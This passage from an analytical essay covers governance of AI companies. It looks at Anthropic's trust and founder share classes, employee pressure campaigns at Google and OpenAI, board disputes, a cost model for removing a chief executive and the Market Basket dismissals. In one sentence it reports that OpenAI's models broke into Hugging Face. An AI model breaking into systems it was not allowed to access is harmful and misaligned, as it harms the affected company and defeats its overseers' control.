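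The trust also has nothing like the OpenAI Foundation committee's explicit right to halt a release. Under the earlier charter, Anthropic had to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. Advance notice gives trustees time to speak to directors, but the directors still make the decision.

### Whether founders and employees can overrule the trust

thezvi reads the prospectus as allowing the founders, together with employees, to overrule the trust. The employees' part would presumably come through Class E, which votes only on special matters. An employee's votes depend almost entirely on how many shares that employee has pledged to charity, so the most generous colleagues have the most say. This class expires when the founders' Class F share does.

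Class E gives employees a formal vote that OpenAI's employees lacked in 2023, but it's unlikely to let them reverse an ordinary decision by the trust. NDTV Profit reports that Class E carries votes on limited matters only, and the right to elect the trust's directors belongs to Class T. More plausibly, founders and employees could, with enough votes, change or remove the trust's powers, which would still be a strong threat against trustees who opposed them.

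How quickly they could carry out the threat depends on the procedure. Delaware law normally requires the board to approve a charter amendment before stockholders vote on it. If that applies here, the founders would need the seventh director's support, or a tie-break, before any employee could vote. If the trust agreement lets stockholders bypass the board, the founders could act much more easily. The override is thezvi's interpretation, not an established fact, and the other press accounts of the prospectus named here do not mention an override.

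### If the trust wanted a new chief executive

Suppose the trustees conclude that the chief executive has misled them about a dangerous model and want him removed, but the other founders support him.

The trustees cannot dismiss him. They can ask the three directors they elected to do it, but those directors have duties to the company and must decide for themselves. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that the trust "cannot determine the everyday decisions of these directors". The trustees can, however, replace any of the three who refuses. Let us assume that all three agree.

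With all seven directors present, a dismissal needs four votes. Dario and Daniela Amodei hold two of the seats that stockholders fill, and the founders' votes decide who holds the third. If these three directors vote against the dismissal, it passes only if the other four all vote for it.

If the seventh director votes for dismissal, the chief executive loses his job by four votes to three. The founders cannot use their 50.1% to prevent this, because stockholders do not vote on who runs the company. He would remain a director, and the founders could keep re-electing him, but they could not make the board reappoint him as chief executive.

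If the seventh director votes against it, the dismissal fails. The trustees could try to replace that director, but they would need the nominating committee's consent, and a committee controlled by the founders would have reason to refuse. Replacing their own three directors would not help, since all three already voted yes. The trustees would have no more votes to use, but they could still argue, publish their concerns or wait for the seventh director to reconsider.

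If the seventh seat were empty, the vote would instead be three to three, and the chief executive's conflict of interest should prevent him from breaking the tie. If the conflict also kept him out of the meeting, the trust's side would win three to two. A founder-controlled committee that left the seat empty to weaken the trust could put the chief executive at risk. This calculation uses Delaware's default voting rules, but a company's bylaws can set stricter ones.

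TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* recounts that Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel in 2023, had reason to tell worried investors and customers that what happened at OpenAI could not happen at Anthropic. TIME attributes the crisis partly to OpenAI's directors having no duty to increase profits for shareholders. Anthropic's directors must at least weigh stockholders' interests against the company's public benefit. This duty might discourage a reckless dismissal of the chief executive but does not prevent one, because a director can reasonably believe that a dishonest chief executive is bad for stockholders too.

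The 2026 arrangement supports Israel better than that duty does. Altman lost his job because four of six directors voted against him. At Anthropic, the founders can rely on three seats and probably block an unwelcome candidate for a fourth. But the same rules make it harder for the trust to remove a chief executive who deserves to go, so they reassure investors partly by weakening oversight.

### If founders, staff or customers threatened to leave

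Imagine that the seventh director sides with the trust and the chief executive is out. The founders could now threaten to resign together. They include the company's president, its chief compute officer and some of its leading researchers, so this would be a serious loss. But they would also give up their formal control. If at least five of the seven left, the Class F share would begin to expire after 90 days and disappear about a year and a half after their departure:

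90 + 450 = 540 days

The trust would keep its seats and have the most influence over who sits on the board. thezvi thinks the trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have left. This gives the founders a reason to stay and fight, one that Altman, who owned no controlling share in OpenAI, did not have.

It may not be enough to save the trust's decision, however. Anthropic could start losing researchers in the first week, long before the founders would lose their vote after 540 days. It had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, nearly seven times as many as OpenAI had during its crisis. Another company would find it difficult to hire them all, but the loss of a few hundred people who train the models would do great damage if they left at once.

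Amazon and Google have the money and computers to employ such a group, and they would not need voting rights to offer it jobs. Like Microsoft in 2023, they would probably prefer a settlement that kept the team in place.

Anthropic's listing also changes employees' incentives. OpenAI's staff worried about losing a single planned sale of their shares, while Anthropic's can sell on an exchange once any restrictions end, so one cancelled deal matters less to them. But the share price would also show within minutes how much investors feared the founders' departure, and the directors would have to explain themselves while employees' savings lost value.

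Customers could add to the pressure on the board. Five of them provided a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*, a Greek account of the prospectus. Revenue for those months exceeded $33 billion, so the five paid more than $8 billion. They probably care more about reliable models than about who is chief executive, but they could move to a competitor if staff departures made them doubt that Anthropic could keep improving its models.

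Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that competitive pressure, rapid growth or the departure of senior people could cause it to drift from its mission, and that this could undermine the culture it credits for much of its success, Newmoney reports. It also stresses that the whole founding team is still in place, which is rare among AI companies. These statements are meant for people buying shares, but they apply equally to trustees considering a dismissal, because the longer Anthropic attributes its success to its seven founders, the more convincing any threat by them to leave becomes.

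The trust's side would have two advantages over OpenAI's old board, neither of which comes from the share classes. Anthropic has so much cash that investors could not quickly make it run short by withholding funding. Trustees might also keep enough of the staff if they had prepared a respected successor and could explain their reasons.

### Protection from investors, at the price of founder control

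The founders' votes protect Anthropic well against its shareholders. According to UA.News, the prospectus acknowledges that these votes could make it harder to carry out an unwanted merger or a tender offer, or to remove directors. Gadinis illustrates the risk of an unwanted takeover with Twitter, where Elon Musk offered so much that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. Anthropic's directors are allowed to consider more than the price, and the founders could also vote a sale down.

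This kind of protection has become common. In 2025, 41% of American companies that went public had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years, according to figures Lichtenberg takes from the finance professor Jay Ritter. Technology companies with several classes also earned investors higher returns in their first three years than those with one. But investors may accept weak voting rights more readily from companies they expect to do well, and good returns don't show whether founders use their freedom for safety.

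Anthropic's founders have given up some business. The Straits Times reports that the prospectus mentions the restricted release of Mythos Preview, a model with strong cybersecurity skills, and the decision not to build image and video generators. These examples count in the founders' favour, though not building the generators may also have been a sensible way to use scarce chips. thezvi is less impressed, and thinks the prospectus plays down how much the company would sacrifice for safety. The prospectus also indicates that Anthropic would slow its development of advanced models only if the rest of the industry did too.

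Founder control is better than investor control if these seven people judge the risks well and remain willing to lose money over them. It is also safer to spread the Class F vote among seven people than to give a single founder a majority, such as Emad Mostaque's at Stability AI. Four founders could restrain the chief executive, and if the founders could not agree, the public's votes would count. But the seven have worked together for years, two are siblings, and all share responsibility for the company's plans. They may judge a colleague poorly even if they are good at resisting outsiders who want more profit.

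The trust exists for that situation, so its lack of control over the seventh seat is the most serious weakness in the structure. Investors already cannot outvote the founders. The trust could add a check on the founders themselves, but it can remove the chief executive only with the vote of a director the founders helped approve. If the founders had no say over that seat, they would still be safe from hostile shareholders, and the trust alone would choose a majority of the board. The founders might answer that trustees can make mistakes too, and that four directors chosen entirely by people with no stake in the company could repeat what OpenAI's board did in 2023.

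By the time of the listing, no publicly reported conflict had shown whether the trust or the founders would win a dispute. The trust's appointments suggest that the two sides can work together, but are little guide to how they would behave in a conflict. The balance should shift towards the trust as founders leave, because the Class F share will eventually expire and the trust's will not. But thezvi expects this shift to happen only well after Anthropic thinks AI will have transformed the world. The trust may therefore have the least power over the founders during the years when the founders' decisions about safety matter most.

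## When employees pressed for restraint: Google and OpenAI

Anthropic's trustees would have a much better chance of overruling the founders if the staff agreed with them. Employees at Google and OpenAI have pressed their managers to hold back, sometimes successfully. So although OpenAI's employees sided against their board in 2023, staff don't always use their power to protect growth and the value of their shares.

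### Project Maven

In 2017 Google began work on Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme that used machine learning to pick out people and vehicles in drone footage. Employees who objected wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to cancel the project and adopt a policy that Google would never build "warfare technology". The New York Times published the letter in April 2018, when about 3,100 people had signed it. About 4,000 eventually signed, just under 5% of the roughly 85,000 people who worked for Google's parent company, and around a dozen employees resigned.

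On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019. A week later Pichai published a set of AI principles that ruled out weapons, as well as surveillance that breaks international norms. Google still finished the contract and said it would keep working with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity. The employees got less than they had asked for, but they changed Google's decision about the contract and, for a time, the company's policy.

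A dozen resignations could not hurt a company of Google's size, but its managers had more reason to worry that other signatories would follow and that AI researchers would refuse to join. The contract was also small. It was reportedly worth $9 million at first, although leaked emails between Google managers mentioned as much as $250 million a year. Even that would have been about 0.2% of the parent company's 2017 revenue of $111 billion.

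Later in 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It cited its new principles, but also said it lacked some of the necessary government certifications, so it may have been unable to win the contract anyway.

In February 2025 Google removed the ban on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, another senior executive, wrote that democracies should lead the development of AI and that companies should work with governments to support national security. Google could make the change without anyone's consent because the pledge was only company policy. Its employees were also in a weaker position than in 2018. Its parent company had cut 12,000 jobs in 2023, and in April 2024 Google fired dozens of employees after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Employees who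 are angry and in demand can win a promise within weeks, but to protect it they must be able to organise again years later, after many of the original signatories have left.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI risked losing their equity if they criticised the company. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement in which they gave up legal claims against it and promised never to disparage it. The agreement also forbade them to reveal that it existed.

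OpenAI's documents allowed it to cancel even vested equity if a former employee did not sign within 60 days. It could also exclude former employees from its tender offers, which gave those who had signed a further reason to stay quiet.

These terms suppressed criticism from some of the people best able to give it. Researchers who leave know the company's safety work from the inside and no longer depend on its managers for a job, so they could be a useful source for directors. Under the exit agreements, a former researcher with $2 million in vested equity would have risked losing it by speaking openly.

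Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign so that he could criticise OpenAI, according to El Observador's *La lista de investigadores que dejaron OpenAI y Anthropic con advertencias públicas*. He has said the equity he risked was about 85% of his family's wealth.

The news site Vox revealed the terms on 17 May 2024. Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision, and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents that contained the provision and carried his signature, though he may not have read them closely. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also released most of them from the promise not to criticise it and removed that promise from its standard paperwork.

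OpenAI gave up very little by dropping the terms, since it said it had never used the power. Keeping them would have done it much more harm, because they threatened the savings of every employee, including those with no particular interest in safety. These were largely the same people who had threatened to resign six months earlier. The episode therefore shows that staff can force management to treat critics better when the critics' interests match their own, but not whether staff would accept a financial loss for the sake of safety.

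### The safety researchers who left in 2024

The exit agreements became public during a series of resignations. El Observador's list of people who left OpenAI with public warnings that year includes William Saunders in February, Kokotajlo in April, Gretchen Krueger, Jan Leike and Carroll Wainwright in May, Todor Markov in June, and Richard Ngo and Rosie Campbell in November. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) reported that Miles Brundage, who led a team on policies to help OpenAI and society prepare for advanced AI, left in October. Kokotajlo estimated that summer that nearly half of the roughly 30 people working on AGI risks had left.

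Leike and Sutskever had led the "superalignment" team, which sought ways to control AI systems much more capable than people. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". By the end of May he had joined Anthropic, in a role that Fortune (2024) described as almost identical to his old one. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, moved there in August. He called the decision personal, according to Data Center Dynamics. Business Insider wrote that Anthropic had become a particularly popular destination for people leaving OpenAI.

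OpenAI dissolved the superalignment team after its leaders left, and later dissolved Brundage's team. Less than two weeks after Leike's departure, it created the Safety and Security Committee, with Altman as a member until he stepped down that September. The resignations may well have hastened the committee's creation, but OpenAI had lost many of the people who could have told the committee what to look for. A spokesperson told Fortune (2024) in August that the company was proud of its safety record.

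The researchers had little bargaining power partly because their departures were spread over nine months and they gave different reasons. Ngo found it hard to trust that his work would benefit the world, while Krueger was concerned about transparency. OpenAI could not have kept them all with one concession, and most of them criticized the company publicly only after resigning, when they could no longer threaten to leave. Their work was also less commercially urgent than their colleagues' work. OpenAI could release its next product without a superalignment team, although it might regret this later.

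Resignations of this kind also leave fewer people inside the company to argue for safety. David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI for more than three years, left in 2026 and published an essay criticising its safety culture. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he thought he should have stayed to fight for a change in the company's thinking but found this next to impossible at the speed OpenAI was moving. OpenAI's heads of safety and ethics also left in August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported, but they left during a wider change of executives, so safety was not necessarily the reason.

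### Greg Brockman's second $25 million

OpenAI's employees had more success in a dispute over political donations. In 2025 Greg Brockman, the company's president, and his wife Anna each gave $12.5 million to Leading the Future, according to election filings cited by Gizmodo. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it doesn't give money to candidates. It supports candidates friendly to the AI industry and had campaigned against state regulation. The group said the couple would give another $25 million in 2026.

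Brockman alone had the right to decide, because the money was his and his wife's. But many employees did not believe outsiders would distinguish his views from OpenAI's. In May 2026 some of them pressed Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, to clarify the company's relationship with the committee, Leading the Future, an employee told the news site Transformer. Lehane had advised on setting it up. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* also quotes an operative in the same political network who named OpenAI as one of his funders. Both OpenAI and Leading the Future deny that the company gave money.

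On 1 June Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, previewed a public statement for staff, according to *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026). OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) said that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI" and that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity. Ten days later Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt terrible about the distraction and had "no plans to donate more at this time". The New York Times reported this only at the end of September, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026).

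In other leaked messages, employees came close to threatening to leave. They warned management that the political involvement was harming OpenAI's reputation and could drive talented people to competitors such as Anthropic, according to Emarat Al Youm's *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك"* (2026), an Arabic summary of Lovely's article. The summary mentions no deadline or number of people ready to leave. But Leike and Schulman had already moved to Anthropic, so managers had good reason to take the warning seriously.

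Brockman may also have had his own doubts. Leading the Future had expected the second payment in the first quarter of 2026, but it had not arrived by the end of March, before the meeting with Lehane. Brockman also told an interviewer in May that he disagreed with some of the ways Leading the Future had used its money. Emarat Al Youm's account of a staff rebellion that forced him to back down may therefore exaggerate the employees' part. He did cite the effect on colleagues as a concern in his message, but he was writing to people he wanted to placate. The protests most likely turned his hesitation into a decision, which he could still reverse.

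*OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reported that seven OpenAI employees had also given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a rival committee that supports candidates who favour tighter safety rules. According to Mission Local, just two OpenAI workers gave that committee $205,000. The $25 million that Brockman withheld was more than 100 times what the seven gave. Even so, Leading the Future had announced more than $100 million in backing and could continue without Brockman's money.

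OpenAI also changed its own lobbying. It had supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability, but in the weeks after employees expressed disappointment, it dropped that support and endorsed a much stronger bill, Transformer reports. The timing alone doesn't prove that the employees caused the change. If they did, it was probably a bigger achievement than stopping the donation, because the stronger bill could impose duties on OpenAI itself.

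### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". One version had 1,171 signatures, and by the autumn there were 1,386.

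By the evening of 28 July, 9.8% of employees at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its DeepMind unit had signed the open letter, according to a count that thezvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. These percentages are rough because the staff totals came from LinkedIn, where profiles can be out of date.

None of the people who signed the letter threatened to quit. It asks a government to prepare for a possible slowdown, but doesn't ask any company to slow down now. thezvi considers this careful wording a strength, because people could sign without agreeing that the time to slow down had come. In 2023, by contrast, OpenAI's employees asked their own board to resign and threatened to quit if it refused.

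The letter's signatories included people who would have to slow down an AI company, among them Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Both companies endorsed the letter. Google gave a much vaguer statement, quoted by Metz and Ghaffary in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*, that it was committed to developing AI safely. At OpenAI and Anthropic, employees and managers together asked for an outside authority that could help restrain the whole industry.

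According to the letter, each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. This pressure also makes threatening to quit less useful. An employee who dislikes OpenAI's politics can move to Anthropic, but one who thinks every leading developer is going too fast has no such alternative. Jacob Coxon, who had helped train models at both companies, left Anthropic in September 2026. He said Anthropic understood the situation but was "trapped in a race" to be first, according to El Observador's Spanish account.

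On the day the letter came out, Altman said in a podcast interview that AI companies "may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). He was talking about the Hugging Face attack, which had given him a strong reason to say so even without the letter. Schulman, by then at Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that the statement helped establish "common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. He also wanted AI companies to start designing ways to slow down before the government got involved. An executive who proposes this can now point to more than a thousand people in the industry who want the option.

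### Three dismissals

Outspoken safety researchers could still lose their jobs after the endorsement. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. The company suspected them of giving details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI's security team had asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages.

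OpenAI said it had fired the researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. The researchers deny the leak and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. OpenAI has not published its evidence. Wang had signed "Pacing the Frontier", but about 350 of her colleagues had too, so her signature is unlikely to be why OpenAI fired her.

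The three asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety auditors work inside the company, and to make sure people can still monitor its models' reasoning. A research leader replied in a memo that OpenAI "strongly agreed" with their recommendations, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. By then the three had lost their jobs and could no longer check from inside whether OpenAI followed the advice. Wang said she worried that employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. If she is right, the dismissals will leave auditors and directors less informed, whatever the reason for them.

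### What made pressure effective

Employees succeeded when they asked for something that management could do in a single step and that everyone could check. Google could let a contract expire, OpenAI could delete a clause, and Brockman could keep his money. The researchers who left OpenAI in 2024 mostly wanted it to give safety a higher priority, which is much harder to check and which a company can claim to be doing already.

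Large numbers helped at Google, but a majority was not necessary. Fewer than 5% of the staff signed the Maven letter, about half the share of Anthropic's employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier". A small group can worry managers who expect others to follow, or whose company will soon need the group's skills. Safety researchers are scarce, but a company willing to take more risk can do without them for longer than it can do without the people who train its models.

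The possibility of moving to a rival probably mattered most in the Brockman dispute. Anthropic does similar research, has enough computing capacity to make a move worthwhile, and has a reputation for greater caution. OpenAI could therefore lose employees over a political donation even if they were happy with their pay and work.

All the successful demands also required little of management, so it is hard to tell how much the other conditions contributed. Google gave up a tiny part of its revenue, and OpenAI gave up a power it said it had never used. Brockman's decision saved him $25 million. Employees have shown that they do not always push for growth, but they did not force a company to delay a major product or give up a large source of income in any of these cases.

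A delay of that kind would probably also lower the value of employees' shares, whereas Google's staff were no poorer after the Maven contract ended and OpenAI's staff were better off without the exit agreements. Kokotajlo was prepared to lose most of his family's wealth for the right to criticise OpenAI, but he made that choice only for himself, and few of his colleagues did the same.

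## When a board's decision holds: the cases compared

The table compares the main disputes over control at AI companies with the Google employees' campaign against Project Maven. "Alternative" means the option that the people who could withdraw the resource would have had if they did so. Anthropic is not included because no conflict between its trust and its founders has become public.

| Dispute | Formal right to decide | Critical resource | Who could withdraw it | Speed | Alternative | Outcome |
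|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Altman's dismissal, 2023 | Nonprofit's directors | Nearly all staff | Employees | Days | Jobs at Microsoft | Directors took Altman back |
| OpenAI, restructuring, 2024–25 | Nonprofit's directors | New capital | Investors | Months | Other investments | Investors got ordinary shares; nonprofit kept the right to choose directors |
| Inflection AI, 2024 | Directors and shareholders | Nearly all staff | Founders and employees | Weeks | Jobs at Microsoft | Team left; investors accepted a payment |
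| Stability AI, 2023–24 | Mostaque, as majority shareholder | Cash | Investors | Months | Other start-ups | Mostaque resigned |
| Thinking Machines Lab, 2026 | Murati, through her deciding vote | Senior researchers | The researchers | Days | Jobs at OpenAI | Zoph's dismissal held; company rebuilt |
| DeepMind, talks until 2021 | Google, as owner | Money and computers | Google | About a year | Google Brain | Google refused independence |
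| Google, Project Maven, 2018 | Google's management | AI researchers | Employees | Months | Other technology companies | Google let the contract expire |

In these cases, the formal right to decide was a poor predictor of whether a decision held. OpenAI's directors and Mostaque had the votes they needed but gave way. Google and Murati prevailed, but they also had the money and computing capacity to cope with departures.

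A board's power is most limited when pressure comes quickly and its opponents have an alternative. Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's employees left the directors no time to find another solution. Investors applied pressure more slowly, so the attorneys general were able to preserve the nonprofit's right to choose directors.

### How much a board can afford to lose

A board that expects people to leave has to decide how large a loss it would accept. Let *V* be the company's value to its mission under the present chief executive, before subtracting *h*, the harm the board expects from keeping that person. After a removal, the company keeps a share *s* of its capacity, and those who leave to work for a less careful rival cause harm *d* there. Removal is worthwhile only if

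*sV* − *d* > *V* − *h*

or, rearranged,

*s* > 1 − (*h* − *d*) / *V*

If *V* = 100, *h* = 30 and *d* = 10, keeping the chief executive is worth 70 and removal is worth 100*s* − 10. Removal is better only if *s* exceeds 0.8, which means the company must lose less than a fifth of its capacity to prevent a harm equal to 30% of its value.

The required share changes a lot with the board's estimates. Each row changes one number and leaves the others as they were.

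| Assumption | *s* must exceed |
|---|---|
| *V* = 100, *h* = 30, *d* = 10 | 0.8 |
| *h* rises to 50 | 0.6 |
| *h* falls to 10 | 1.0 |
| *d* falls to 0 | 0.7 |
| *d* rises to 30 | 1.0 |
| *V* rises to 200 | 0.9 |

If *s* must exceed 1, the company would have to work better without the chief executive, as can happen when investors refuse to fund a company until its founder has gone. Otherwise, removal makes sense only if it prevents more harm than the people who leave would do elsewhere. A more valuable company has more to lose from disruption, which raises the required share, but a bad chief executive can usually do more harm there, which lowers it.

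*d* depends on *s*, because a rival gains more when more people leave. Suppose every point of capacity lost causes half a point of harm elsewhere. At *s* = 0.8, this gives the 10 in the example. If only 5% of the capacity remained, roughly what OpenAI's directors risked if everyone who signed the letter left, *d* would be 47.5 and removal would be worth 5 − 47.5 = −42.5. These numbers are invented, and *h* = 30 is not an estimate of anything Altman did. But they show how an employer that hires everyone who leaves hurts a safety-minded board in two ways, by reducing the capacity its company keeps and by increasing the harm done elsewhere.

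The test can also express Toner's view that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. With *s* = 0, removing the chief executive is worthwhile only if *h* is greater than *V* + *d*. If the staff scattered and did no harm elsewhere, the board would have to believe that the chief executive would do more than 100 points of harm, making the company worse than no company at all. If the staff all went to the rival, *d* would be 50 and the harm would have to exceed 150 points.

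### What the test leaves out

The inequality treats lost capacity as permanent. Thinking Machines rebuilt its staff within months, and a board that expects a similar recovery can accept a much lower *s* for a while. The harm from keeping a chief executive can also last for years, and may grow once the executive sees that the directors won't act.

The inequality also assumes that the successor does no harm, that the board's only options are removal and doing nothing, and that a removal lasts. At OpenAI, the dismissal caused disruption, Altman returned anyway, and three directors lost their seats. For the board's purposes, this was probably worse than never having dismissed him, and the inequality does not account for this outcome.

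The most serious problem is that the board gets its estimates largely from its executives, who have strong reason to predict a disaster. A chief executive can also lower *s* deliberately, by keeping important relationships to themselves or filling senior posts with loyal friends. A board that applied the test mechanically would then keep the chief executive *because* they had made themselves hard to remove. Directors should therefore ask both how low *s* is and why.

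### Why departures can cascade

Even honest executives would struggle to estimate *s*, because people watch one another before they decide to leave. Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) studies choices whose costs and benefits depend on how many others make the same choice. A person's *threshold* is the number or proportion of others who must act before the benefits of acting begin to exceed the costs for that person, who then acts too.

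Suppose ten researchers are deciding whether to sign a protest letter, and each has a threshold, the number of others who must sign first. The thresholds are different for each researcher and run from 0 to 9. The researcher with threshold 0 signs, which prompts the one with threshold 1 to sign, then the one with threshold 2, and so on until all ten have signed.

If one person's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first researcher still signs, but the other nine are waiting for at least two signatures, so the letter gets only one signature. The average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6. Granovetter made the same comparison with groups of 100, where this change determines whether everyone acts or only one person does.

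A director who interviewed both groups beforehand would have found almost the same mood in each. A board also can't tell how strongly people feel from the number of signatures, because many who signed at OpenAI may have had high thresholds and would never have protested on their own.

This makes averages misleading. Suppose directors see a 70% chance that the company keeps 95% of its capacity and a 30% chance of a cascade that leaves it with 10%. On average it keeps

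0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.695

In the original example the board needed more than 0.8, so this removal fails the test even though it would probably go well. It would pass only if the chance of a cascade were below about 18%.

An outside job offer can set off a cascade of signatures that would otherwise have stalled. Suppose another company promises to hire all ten researchers in the group where only one signed, and the other nine each need one fewer companion as a result. The thresholds become 0, 1, 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 8, and all ten sign. Microsoft's offer probably had this effect at OpenAI, on top of the money it promised.

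The simple version gives every colleague equal weight. In a real research group, more people will follow a respected team leader who resigns than a stranger in another department, so a board needs to know who might leave first as well as how many might follow.

### Why signing is cheaper than leaving

People who sign a letter threatening to resign keep their salary and unvested shares, and nobody can hold them to the threat. Their main risk is that the chief executive's opponents win and remember who signed, and this risk shrinks as more people sign. Someone who resigns loses pay and perhaps shares, however many colleagues do the same, unless a new employer makes up the difference.

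Thresholds for leaving should therefore be higher. Suppose each researcher in the original group of ten needs three more colleagues to join them in resigning than in signing, so their thresholds for resigning run from 3 to 12. All ten sign, but nobody is willing to resign first, so they all stay if the board ignores them. But if three colleagues from outside the group have already left, one researcher follows them, then another, until all ten have gone. When OpenAI's letter appeared, Altman, Brockman and Pachocki had already left.

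Directors who receive such a letter cannot tell which of these situations they are in. They may reasonably discount the signatures, since some people will always sign and stay. But employees can also see from a public list how many others are angry, which can make them more willing to leave. Ignoring the threat is safe only if the signers are bluffing, and the directors find that out only afterwards.

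### Market Basket: the same chief executive, removed twice

Market Basket, a New England supermarket chain, offers an unusual comparison because its boards removed the same chief executive, Arthur T. Demoulas, in 2014 and 2025.

Two branches of the Demoulas family owned the supermarket chain Market Basket in 2014. That June, the board dismissed the chief executive, Arthur T. Demoulas, after his cousins' branch gained a majority on it. *We Are Market Basket* (Ton, Kochan and Reavis, 2015) reports that most of the 200 office staff, 300 warehouse workers and 65 drivers walked out on 18 July. They made up at most 2.3% of the company's 25,000 employees, but deliveries from its warehouses stopped. Store employees picketed in their own time and asked customers to shop elsewhere, and some suppliers stopped selling to the chain.

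The company lost hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue and nearly went bankrupt, according to the Delaware judge J. Travis Laster in *DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas* (2026). Ton and colleagues write that all the stores stayed open, but a former director testified that they all eventually closed. After six weeks, Demoulas and his three sisters agreed to buy out the cousins for $1.6 billion, and he returned to his job.

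No rival had offered to hire Market Basket's staff and match their pay, and those who walked out went unpaid for six weeks. The dismissal was still reversed, so employees don't always need an outside employer to reverse one. But Market Basket's customers could easily shop at other supermarkets nearby, and they did much of the damage by doing so. The company also held out for six weeks, whereas OpenAI's directors gave way in five days.

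By 2025 the sisters were at odds with their brother. The sisters together owned 60% of the company and he owned 28%, according to NHPR's *Market Basket board had authority to remove Artie T. Demoulas, judge rules* (2026). Since 2019 they had gradually replaced his allies on the board with outsiders, who asked him for budgets, approval of large investments and a say in choosing his successor. Laster found that he made no real progress on any of these.

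In April 2025 the directors heard that his lieutenants were telling store managers to be ready to choose sides. That spring he also paid employees $15 million in bonuses, without asking the board, to thank them for 2014. The bonuses came to only about $500 for each of more than 30,000 employees, but the directors believed he was securing support for a fight.

The directors hired a law firm and three public relations firms, and set up a committee that excluded the chief executive's last ally on the board. On 28 May they suspended him with pay, along with his lieutenants, his children and his brother-in-law. The law firm's investigators concluded that he had condoned, and probably organised, plans for a walkout if he lost his job. Mediation failed, and the directors dismissed him on 9 September. The chief financial officer took over temporarily.

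The second removal held. Employees kept working this time, the Salem News (2025) reported. Laster upheld the dismissal in April 2026, and Demoulas decided not to appeal, though he still considers it unjust, according to Boston 25 News' *Ex-Market Basket CEO Arthur T. Demoulas won’t fight court ruling*. The board then made Chuck Casassa president. He had started at the company as a teenage bagger in 1976, according to the Concord Monitor's *Operations director will take over as Market Basket president* (2026).

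### What had changed at Market Basket

Ownership explains more of the difference than the court's ruling, which explains little because the board had the votes in 2014 too. The cousins had tried to sell their shares in 2010, so the 2014 protesters were pressing people who were willing to sell at the right price. In 2025 the board insisted that the company was not for sale. One director had valued it at $4.8 billion or more the year before, which would put the sisters' 60% at nearly $3 billion.

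In 2025 the directors also suspended the likely organisers, with pay, before a walkout could start. In Granovetter's terms, this took the people with the lowest thresholds out of the workplace. Two of them still went on to visit more than 25 of the company's properties to seek support, until the company obtained an injunction. In 2014, by contrast, the board dismissed eight managers after the protest had begun, which probably made their colleagues angrier.

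Employees had less reason in 2025 than in 2014 to fear what would follow. In 2014 the board appointed two outsiders as joint chief executives, one from a competing supermarket group and one from an electronics retailer, and staff expected a sale and lower pay. In 2025 a long-serving insider took charge, and the board promised to keep profit sharing and low prices.

Demoulas's supporters did not give a clear signal either. Eight weeks after the suspension, two of his closest lieutenants said publicly that a boycott was a matter of personal choice, according to GBH News' *Latest family feud at Market Basket has customers asking what to do* (2025). In August his campaign promoted a newspaper column calling for a boycott, but by then the shops had been running without him for two months.

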